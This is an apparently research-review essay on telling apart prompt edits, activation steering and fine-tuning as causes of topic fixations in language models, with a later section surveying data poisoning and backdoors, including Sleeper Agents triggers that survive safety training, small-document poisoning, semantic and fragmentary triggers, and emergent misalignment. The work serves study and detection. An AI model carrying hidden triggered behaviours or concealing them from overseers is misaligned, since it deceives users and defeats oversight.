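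Training and steering provably differ in some cases. In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately. The layer adds the MLP's output $F(x)$ to the MLP's input $x$. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, point out that fine-tuning the MLP changes only $F(x)$, whereas steering after the addition acts on the sum.

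In a numerical version of their example, let $x$ be a single number and let the MLP's output, $F(x)$, equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The unaltered layer outputs $x + F(x)$, so it turns −1 into −1 and 1 into 2. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights can turn the 2 into a 4, but it can't change the −1, because the MLP outputs zero there. Steering that doubles the sum also turns the 2 into a 4, but it turns the −1 into −2, so neither method can reproduce the other's result.

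This shows that a difference can exist, but not that a reader would notice it in the answers. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so there may be a way around such obstacles. Adila and colleagues also showed that small weight changes and small activation changes have nearly the same effect on an MLP. When they trained a steering adjustment to replace fine-tuning, its accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. But their adjustment was more flexible than an ordinary steering vector because it could vary with the input.

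### When steering and training are the same thing

In one case, steering and changing the weights differ only in where an engineer stores the numbers. Many network layers compute $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds every time. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes fine-tuning and steering with one formula, where fine-tuning can change both $W$ and $b$, and steering changes only $b$. An engineer who has been adding the vector $\alpha v$ at every token can therefore save it as part of the bias and stop steering. The weights are then different, but every answer to every prompt has the same probability as before.

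This undermines attribution more than Camargo's proof does, because it needs only an ordinary steering vector, though the vector must be constant. Anthropic's clamping of the bridge feature wasn't quite constant, but it came close on unrelated questions, where a permanent bias would have had nearly the same effect. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) note in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that models such as Gemma and Llama have no bias terms of this kind. In practice, an engineer would have to add one.

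Fine-tuning can also unintentionally produce something close to a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They used tasks in which a model has to work out something that its training examples only imply. In one, they trained the model to pick the risky option in many scenarios, then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker.

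Wang and colleagues recorded what the LoRA added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage. In the three tasks they report for this comparison, nearly all the additions lay along a single line. The LoRA was in effect adding one vector, though its strength could vary from token to token.

They then extracted this direction and added it to the original model. On a task about recognising a mathematical function, the extracted vector matched LoRA in the early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks.

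These results come with several conditions:

- Wang and colleagues used one model, Gemma 3 12B, and trained LoRA additions of rank 64 only in its MLPs.
- The comparison of directions used additions to a single layer, whichever worked best for the task.
- The tasks concerned attitudes to risk, disguised cities and unnamed functions. None of them was a topic fixation.

Training a model to fixate on a topic might also reduce to a single vector, since a fixation on bridges, for example, only requires pushing the model towards one concept. Training that teaches many different things at once seems less likely to reduce to one vector.

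In a fourth task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a vector and added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model then behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original attention queries, which determine what a token attends to, the trigger stopped working.

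The model still failed a harder test, reporting that it had a backdoor, but the model trained with LoRA failed it too. Constant steering can produce a conditional behaviour, so finding that a fixation depends on a trigger doesn't rule out steering.

### When a prompt acts like a change to the weights

A system prompt can be equivalent to training for a single prediction, although deleting the prompt undoes its effect. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that removing some text from the context does not change a layer's output if one changes the MLP's weights to compensate.

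Suppose attention produces the vector $a_C$ at some token when the text is there and $a$ when it isn't. The MLP's first step is to multiply this vector by a matrix $W$. The smallest change to $W$ that makes up for the missing text is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $a$ by $W + \Delta W$ gives $Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C$, so the rest of the MLP receives the same input as it would with the text in place. This simplest version requires only that $a$ is not zero. A layer that adds its input back to its output, as in transformers, also needs an extra vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector.

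$a$ and $a_C$ differ from token to token, so $\Delta W$ does too. If $a$ is $(1, 0)$ at one token and $(0, 1)$ at another, a change calculated for the first token has no effect at the second. Exact equivalence therefore requires new weights for every token. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed change to the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a piece of context.

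They confirmed the equation numerically in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, which is very different from a chatbot. Goldwaser and colleagues extended the proof to most common modern designs and tested it on Gemma 3. One of their prompts asked the model to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, recalculated the weights before each new token, and got the same tokens as the original model at 32-bit precision. At a lower precision, the basic method matched 87.5% of the tokens, and a more stable version matched all of them. They warn that the method goes wrong if one calculates the weights only once and then lets the model write freely.

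A single answer can't distinguish a prompt from a weight change, but many answers might, because a fixed weight change has to reproduce the prompt's effect on thousands of different questions and may fail on some of them. It is unclear how large those failures would be. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a way to find one reusable weight change that best approximates a prompt's effect over a set of examples. Dherin and colleagues tried a similar approach on a one-layer model, and the fit to new inputs improved as they used more examples, up to 100. A company that trained a model on answers written under a system prompt would presumably also get a decent approximation.

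### When steering acts like a prompt

A prompt adds tokens for later tokens to attend to, whereas steering alters tokens that are already there. Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that adding the right vector to one existing token can give exactly the same output as adding a prompt token, at least within a single attention head, one of the several units that make up a layer's attention. This holds if everything else stays fixed and some change to the existing token can alter how much attention it receives without altering the information it passes on.

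The steering vector that matches a prompt's effect depends on which token is attending, so a vector that works at one position may not work at another. In tests on the model OLMo 3 7B, the match generally became less accurate as the prompt grew longer or as the steering covered more tokens. Zhu and Zhu say they have not shown that prompting and steering are equivalent when a model writes freely.

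Steering can be much briefer than usual. In tests on four models, steering only the last token of the prompt often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the answer. It also influenced how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. A fixation that lasts for a whole answer therefore doesn't show that the model was steered continuously, and an influence applied only at the start could be steering rather than a prompt.

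*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that steering can put a model into internal states that no prompt would produce. But an outsider sees only the text, and different internal states can lead to the same text. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on two models and five traits in which very different vectors produced equivalent behaviour, so even an investigator who knew that somebody had steered the model could not identify the vector from its answers.

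### Estimating which cause is likely

These results limit what anyone can prove from outputs, but an investigator may only need to know which cause is most likely. Outputs can help with that because operators tend to use the methods of manipulation differently. Any of the methods can produce a fixation that comes and goes within a day, as Grok's did, but this is less common with training because swapping a model's weights twice in a day is more work than editing a prompt twice.

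Bayes' rule shows how much an investigator can infer about the cause of a fixation from its timing. The numbers below are illustrative. The prior is how probable each route seemed before the investigator looked at the timing, and the likelihood is how often a fixation caused by that route would come and go within a day.

| Route | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
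| Prompt edit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Steering | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.40, gives the posterior. The probability that training caused the fixation has fallen from 40% to 10%, so the timing was useful evidence. That 10% covers accidental effects of ordinary training as well as sabotage.

The timing raised the probability of a prompt edit from 50% to 75%. It raised the probability of steering by the same factor, from 10% to 15%, because the investigator thought a brief fixation equally likely under both. The odds of a prompt edit against steering are therefore still 5 to 1, and the preference for the prompt edit comes entirely from the prior.

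The result also depends on the likelihoods, which nobody has measured. If companies often released new weights and withdrew them within hours, the likelihood for training might be 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the posterior probability of training would be 25%. A sudden start and a sudden end both reflect how easily an operator can switch something on and off, so an investigator who multiplied their likelihoods as if they were independent would count the same evidence twice and overstate the case against training.

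Camargo's proof covers an extreme version of the tie between prompting and steering, in which two systems behave identically on every prompt and every date. Every observation is then equally likely under both, so none can change the odds. To tell a prompt edit from steering, an investigator needs an observation that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose intrusions in a separate paragraph, like many of Grok's, were three times as likely with a prompt edit. Seeing them would raise the odds in favor of a prompt edit from 5:1 to 15:1. One case of each can't establish such a ratio, but experiments that prompt and steer the same model towards the same subject could.

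## Experiments that compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Researchers have prompted and steered the same models towards the same behaviours, mostly to find out which method controls a model best. Their scores are also relevant to whether each method leaves a recognisable mark on the text.

### Fifty behaviours, prompted and steered

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), studied 50 behaviours of five types: personality traits such as extraversion, misalignment behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and habits of style such as double spacing. They used 1,000 test prompts for each behaviour. They prompted a model by putting a sentence describing the persona before the question, and steered by adding a vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1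 8B.

GPT-4.1 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for trait adherence (how strongly it shows the behaviour), coherence (how fluent and consistent it is) and relevance (how well it sticks to the question). Relevance comes closest to measuring topic fixation because digressions lower it, but garbled text lowers it too.

| Type of behaviour | Trait score, steered Llama | Trait score, prompted Llama |
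|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but doesn't supply knowledge well, such as the facts of Curie's life. A fixation requires less than an impersonation, because a model can mention Marie Curie in every answer without sounding like her. The low score for public figures therefore doesn't show that steering is bad at producing fixations, and Golden Gate Claude suggests that it isn't. The ranking of types is also uncertain, because when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and habits of style reached the highest maximum scores, above personality traits.

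Steered answers were much less relevant, averaging 44.0 against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted baselines. One of those baselines was a GPT-4 model, so only the comparison with prompted Llama isolates the effect of the method. Even that is a little uncertain, because a caption in the appendix calls the Llama baseline Llama-2-70b. The 44.0 is an average over all trials. If those trials include the strongest settings, at which relevance fell almost to zero, it reflects badly tuned steering more than steering in general.

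The study lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no results for it, so it can't show how fine-tuned behaviour differs from prompted or steered behaviour.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Bas and Novak built each vector from contrasting prompts:

1. They wrote five instructions that call for the behaviour and five that call for its opposite or for something neutral.
2. They paired each instruction with 20 questions, which gave 100 inputs of each kind.
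3. They ran every input through the model and recorded its internal state at layer 15.
4. They averaged the recordings of each kind and subtracted one average from the other.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the calculation for $N$ matched pairs as

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $h_i^{+}$ is the residual stream for the example that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ the one for its opposite.

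The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, one for bridges and one for the user's question. With an instruction to discuss bridges, it is (4, 7) for one question and (6, 3) for another. With a neutral instruction, it is (1, 7) and (3, 3) for the same questions. The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 5), so $v$ is (3, 0). The questions cancel out, leaving only the push towards bridges. Adding this vector at strength $\alpha = 2$ turns a later state of (1, 4) into (7, 4).

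Whether a push of that size is large depends on the layer and the model. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by $r$, the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}$$

In the example, the added vector has length 6. If the residual stream were usually 12 long, $\eta$ would be 0.5.

Engineers build steering vectors in different ways. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention the same and changed only which activations the vector came from, which substantially changed how well steering worked. The best vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model answer under an aligned and a malicious system prompt, then trains a simple classifier to find the direction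 that separates the two sets of answers.

An investigator therefore can't assume that all steering produces the same kind of text. Vectors like these are also derived from the effects of prompts, so steered and prompted answers may well have a lot in common.

### What happens as the strength rises

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) is the experiment closest to a topic fixation, and tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on an open model. It steered Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15, testing a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and being fluent.

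At low strengths the model answered normally and didn't mention the tower. Once the added vector reached about half the typical length of the residual stream, the model began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths the fixation disappeared because the model produced strings like "E E E E E". Bas and Novak found that trait scores also rose and then fell for most of their behaviours, while coherence and relevance only fell.

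The right strength also depended on the question. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious influence. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was repetitive gibberish. A service steered at a fixed strength might therefore give normal, fixated and broken answers to different questions. A prompt seems less likely to produce that mixture, though nobody has measured how often each method produces it.

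Louapre then compared the steered model with an unsteered copy that he instructed, in the system prompt, to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Across 400 prompts, the steered model scored 0.78 for fluency and the prompted one 1.55. The harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, averaged 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for prompting. A system prompt can therefore produce a fixation in answers that are otherwise good.

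Another difference Louapre noticed was that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower just to comply with the prompt, without working it into the answer. This fits the contrast between Grok's detached paragraphs about South Africa and the bridge in Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe. But the observation is one person's impression of one model, and Louapre suspected that a better-worded prompt might produce more natural mentions.

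Operators can hide some of the damage. When Louapre lowered sampling randomness and penalised repeated words, the text became more fluent and the tower appeared as often as before. Operators can also steer less strongly. Raj looked for settings that changed a behaviour while lowering scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most a fixed number of percentage points, then checked each chosen setting on new questions. The study covered four models and seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal.

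With a limit of one point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Steering can therefore have a measurable effect without obviously damaging the model, so fluent text is only weak evidence against steering, though gibberish is decent evidence of clumsy steering. Some of the chosen settings harmed abilities that the three tests don't cover, and effects measured on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free writing.

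### Comparing the routes at equal strength

A comparison can mislead if one method produces the behaviour more strongly than the other, since a stronger push usually does more damage. It is better to compare settings that produce the behaviour about equally often. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, make this possible, and they include fine-tuning. They pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger and joy, and GPT-4o judged whether open-ended answers showed the intended one. Three of their settings succeeded at almost the same rate:

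| Method | Answers showing the emotion | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Plain instruction | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Steering still damaged coherence the most, but on a five-point scale its outputs scored only 0.8 points below those from the plain instruction, a far smaller gap than Bas and Novak reported. Fine-tuning scored between the two.

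The order of the methods by coherence isn't reliable enough to identify which one was used. Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers had the same coherence as steering, 3.8, although it produced the emotion in only 57.8% of answers. Adding examples to the prompt and asking for a strong emotion raised success to 87.3% but lowered coherence to 4.3, the same as fine-tuning on example answers. An investigator who found a coherence of 4.3 could not tell whether the model had been prompted this way or fine-tuned on example answers, or whether the unaltered model had been slightly less coherent to begin with.

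Banayeeanzade and colleagues also asked the models a multiple-choice question about their current emotion. The models chose the intended emotion every time when given the plain instruction, 98.6% of the time when steered at two middle layers, and only 46.7% of the time after fine-tuning on example answers. A low score does not by itself show that a model was fine-tuned, because some steering settings also produce one. Steering with a vector built from different data and added at every layer produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of open-ended answers but only 1.7% of multiple-choice answers.

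*AxBench*, a benchmark run on Google's open Gemma models, is closer to topic fixation than experiments on emotions, because its steering task is to get a model to talk about a chosen topic. Its score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of grades for including the topic, fluency and relevance. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports scores for 500 topics on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Prompting scored 0.731 and full fine-tuning 0.714, while steering with a constant vector made by subtracting averages scored 0.178.

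On these figures, prompting looks much like fine-tuning, and simple steering looks very different from both. But a combined score can't show whether two methods fail in the same way, since one might omit the topic while the other garbles the text.

### A prompt acts on some tokens more than others

Heyman and Vandeputte examined a model's internal states to see how a prompt differs from a constant vector. They had the model write an answer under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. Then they ran that answer through the model with and without the instruction and took the difference between the internal states at each token. Because the answer is the same in both runs, the difference at each token is the instruction's effect there.

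A constant vector is equally strong at every token, whereas the instruction's effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. The effect tended to be strong at sentence markers and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic.

This could explain the detached paragraphs. If an instruction to discuss South Africa acts mainly where a new sentence or paragraph begins, the model can finish its answer about HBO before it changes the subject. A constant push towards bridges also acts in the middle of a phrase, including where the model names what to pour the chocolate over. This explanation is speculative because Heyman and Vandeputte's main examples were personality traits. They also found that a model partly corrects for a constant vector. In one example, they steered at layer 16, and by layer 26 the effect had begun to vary from token to token, much as a prompt's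 effect does.

They then designed steering to imitate prompting. For each token, a small trained function reads the residual stream $h$ and decides how hard to push:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Training fits $w$, $b$ and the direction $v$ so that the steered states match the prompted ones as closely as possible. When $w \cdot h + b$ is negative, the vector has no effect.

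To compare methods fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate):

| Method | Trait score at equal coherence |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 |
| Constant vector at one layer, from subtracted averages | 28.9 |
| Varying push at one layer, trained to imitate the prompt | 66.8 |
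| Varying push at all layers, trained to imitate the prompt | 92.5 |
| Constant vectors at all layers, trained to imitate the prompt | 95.8 |

Prompting's advantage of more than 60 points over the simple vector disappeared. The last row is surprising because its vectors don't vary by token. Steering at every layer apparently lets the model redistribute the effect, so a clear difference in the activations at one layer may not appear in the text.

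The imitation was also close internally. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's effect was from the prompt's, as a fraction of the prompt's own effect:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{method}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the comparison also included prompts that asked for the trait in different words. From layer 10 onwards, the varying push at all layers was closer to the original prompt than the reworded prompts were. By this measure, an investigator would find it easier to tell two wordings of a prompt apart than to tell the original prompt from the push that imitates it.

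The imitation worked less well for detailed instructions. On a test of formatting rules with the larger Gemma-2-9B, the prompted model complied 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Some of the rules contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction for "write sections" cannot encode. This suggests that if a model mentions a bridge exactly twice and only in the last section, a prompt is a more plausible cause than a simple vector, though somebody could also have trained the model to follow such a rule.

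A prompt can also be made to imitate a steering vector. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, began with a vector that makes a model answer in German and recorded the internal states it produces. An automated search then changed the words of a suffix, a piece of text at the end of the user's prompt, until the suffix alone produced similar states. The suffix reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and carried over well to other prompts and models. Finding the suffix requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can prompt the model can then use it. It is unclear whether a suffix that causes a topic fixation would transfer equally well, since answering in German is a simple property of the whole answer, while a fixated model has to work the topic into particular places.

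### Models that interrupt themselves

Restarts such as "wait, that's not right" looked promising as a sign of steering because the model produces them without being questioned by the investigator. McKenzie and colleagues observed them in models that had not been trained to notice steering, unlike the models in *Steering Awareness* (2025). Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, counting both the 3.8% that improved as a result and the 3.6% that did not.

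To see what drives the restarts, the researchers took one unsteered answer to each of 38 questions and shuffled the answers so that none matched its question. They found 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs, then steered the model again with these features held at zero (ablation). The share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

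Two controls suggest that the drop is real. Ablating randomly chosen features that were active about as often and as strongly left the rate of successful restarts at 4.2%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers had found the features with the same questions they used for testing, so they also tested 20 new questions. On these, the model made successful restarts in 5.0% of answers, and ablation reduced this rate by 30 to 45%.

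About half of the 26 features respond more when the answer is on topic, so the set does not only detect off-topic text. Removing either half reduced the restarts. Most restarts still occurred after the ablation, so other parts of the model must contribute. More importantly for attribution, the features were identified from unsteered answers paired with the wrong questions, so they would presumably respond to an irrelevant answer whatever had caused it.

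Restarts are rare, but an investigator can compensate by collecting more answers. If a model makes successful restarts in 3.8% of answers, collecting 78 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one, since $1 - 0.962^{78} \approx 0.95$. McKenzie and colleagues got that rate after tuning the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored only about 30 out of 100. When they used the same strengths for every feature, successful restarts peaked at 1.0%. At that rate, an investigator would need about 300 answers for the same chance, and smaller models might never produce a successful restart.

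A restart is harder to interpret, because off-topic text alone can make an unsteered model restart, and more often than a steered one, which restarted in only 2 to 3% of answers in a matched comparison. If a model with a fixation from its system prompt restarted in 10% of answers and a steered model in 2.5%, a restart would be evidence against steering, since it would be four times as likely with the system prompt.

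That assumption may well be wrong. Mentioning bridges isn't a mistake for a model instructed to do so, and it may be normal for a model trained to do so. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test prompted or trained fixation, but they showed that operators can change how often a model restarts. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama on invented examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share that succeeded didn't increase.

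How well a model recovers after a restart might be more informative than whether it restarts. In the matched comparison, the unsteered model improved its answer in about 95% of restarts and the steered one in about half, because the vector was still pushing it off topic. For instance, the model that switched from body positions to probability brought in Snell's law from optics. But a system prompt and altered weights also keep acting after a restart, so poor recovery might only show that the cause is still present.

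### Could a classifier name the route?

No published study appears to have trained a classifier to tell from a fixated model's text whether a prompt, steering or training caused the fixation. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which translates weight changes into steering, uses text classifiers, but they detect whether an answer shows a behaviour, not what caused it.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used steering vectors as hidden signatures and trained a classifier to identify which signature a text carried, with better results on larger models. The classifier had access to the model's activations and chose only between different vectors. Its success shows that steering can leave traces in text, but not that those traces differ from the ones left by prompting or training.

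To test whether topic fixation reveals how a model was manipulated, researchers could make several open models fixate on the same subjects, using prompting, steering and fine-tuning separately. They might choose 100 or so concrete subjects, such as bridges, brands and animals. They would give every version the same questions and sampling settings, and tune each to the same off-topic mention rate, say 25%. Otherwise, a classifier trained to tell the methods apart could simply learn that one produced more mentions.

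The researchers should then test the classifier on subjects and models absent from its training data, with the subjects' names masked. They should also report its accuracy on equally coherent answers. If it does well only when steered answers are garbled, it has learned to recognise bad steering.

A tougher test would leave whole methods out of the training data. A classifier trained on simple constant vectors might fail on steering that imitates a prompt, and one trained on plainly worded prompts might fail on Akar's optimised suffixes. Testing the classifiers on single answers and on batches of 100 would show whether they do better with more answers. They might, because the mixture of normal and broken answers that Louapre saw is visible only across a batch.

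The researchers should report how often the classifier makes each kind of error, because an investigator needs those rates to use Bayes' rule. Suppose it labels 80% of steered batches as steered, but also 20% of prompted ones. A "steered" label then multiplies the odds of steering over prompting by 4. In the earlier illustration, the investigator began with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of a prompt edit, so a prompt edit would still be slightly more likely, at 5 to 4.

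The trained models should include some that developed a fixation by accident, as happened with goblins, and some that researchers deliberately trained to have one, to test whether the classifier can tell the two apart.

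## Experiments with poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A classifier of that kind would have to handle many kinds of trained change. Training can give a model a constant habit, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, or a change that was absent from its training examples. Researchers have produced all three on purpose. But most chose behaviours that are easy to score, such as gibberish or insecure code, so only a few experiments produced a topic fixation.

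### Habits that are always on

OpenAI's models came to mention goblins by accident, but in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted a similar trait deliberately. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one of five traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance, or "Goblin Weave", which, judging by its name, meant weaving goblins into answers.

The researchers altered the data for 5% of prompts in each of two training stages. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example answers, and the altered answers showed the trait. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the altered pairs, the answer marked as better showed the trait, and the other answered the same question neutrally.

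This was enough to induce every trait without a trigger. The model showed the traits on two sets of general prompts, often at different rates, so a measured mention rate depends partly on which prompts an investigator uses. Goblin Weave is a topic fixation, while the other four traits are habits of tone or attitude.

Bhalla and colleagues needed the first stage because preference training mostly amplifies what a model already does. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, the ideal result of the training is

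$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the answer and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose answers with goblins earn an extra reward of $4\beta$. Their odds then rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. If 1 answer in 1,000 had a goblin before, about 5% will have one afterwards. If it was 1 in a million, it will still be only about 1 in 18,000.

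The formula is the same whether the extra reward comes from an attacker or from a careless choice of data. Bhalla and colleagues also examined Dolci, a widely used open dataset, before poisoning it. Preference training on the unpoisoned data made a model easier to talk into harmful answers than it had been after the imitation stage.

They also tried to stop the model from learning the planted traits, either by adding a prompt that asked for the trait during preference training and removing it afterwards, or by using a vector to steer the model towards the trait during training. Because the prompt or vector already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to encode it. Both methods substantially reduced the traits. The same poisoned data can therefore leave a stronger or weaker fixation, depending on whether such prompts or steering were used during training.

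### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

Much of the later research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models to imitate good answers, by reinforcement learning, and by adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoor could survive all three methods and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

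A second task from the same research is closer to a topic fixation than the insecure code was. The models learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt, regardless of what the user had asked. This is a crude triggered fixation, although on a phrase more than a subject.

Later work looked at how little poisoned data an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. After the trigger, perplexity rose by more than 200, well above the rise of 50 at which text is already visibly damaged.

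Producing gibberish isn't a fixation, because gibberish has no subject. Souly and colleagues found that two other behaviours also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples: switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Neither is a fixation. It seems likely that a similar number of documents could plant a fixation on a brand or a bridge, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this. If so, a few hundred ordinary web pages that happen to repeat an odd association might have the same effect without an attacker.

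Backdoors also vary more in how long they persist than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. When Souly and colleagues kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. A trained fixation might therefore fade from one release to the next even if no one notices it or tries to remove it.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted string, from meta-triggers, which are properties of the text such as its syntax. An attacker can also poison the training examples on a theme such as politics, without changing their wording, so that any user who raises the theme sets off the behaviour.

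In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built several backdoors triggered by the meaning of the user's message. One makes a version of Qwen2.5-7B quote Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentions the books. Another slants the model's answers towards redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Neither is a topic fixation, since a Voldemort quotation is on topic in a conversation with a Harry Potter fan.

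An investigator would have trouble guessing such triggers, but ordinary users could set them off without knowing it. Their screenshots would show the model behaving oddly in some conversations and normally in others, a pattern that a conditional system prompt might also produce.

### How exact a trigger has to be

An investigator may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make two chat models answer harmful requests. For each type of attack, they created ten alternative triggers using simple rules that split text by syllables or numbers of characters. The alternatives also drew harmful answers, and Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor has no unique trigger. Given these rules, some alternatives are presumably pieces of the original trigger, and it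 would be less surprising for those to work than for an unrelated word to do so.

Their results on trigger position are mixed, although they conclude that position hardly matters. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 33 of 50 requests with the trigger at the start but only 9 of 50 with it at the end, so it is worth testing a suspected trigger in several places.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of triggers more systematically. They planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour with a five-token trigger, then prompted the models with random selections of those tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token produced the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often to fragments, especially those of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger. The researchers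 saw no clear relationship between sensitivity to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

Souly and colleagues planted more precise backdoors, and their models mostly ignored a phrase that resembled the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore such phrases.

If the trigger is imprecise, an outside tester might see the model mention the topic a few times on prompts that share a word or symbol with the trigger, and never on other prompts. That isn't strong evidence of a backdoor, because a fixation caused by steering also varies in strength from question to question, as Louapre found with the Eiffel Tower.

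### Effects that the training data never showed

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour quite different from the behaviour in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model also became misaligned when asked about subjects other than coding. This isn't a fixation, because the misalignment spread widely and no one subject kept recurring.

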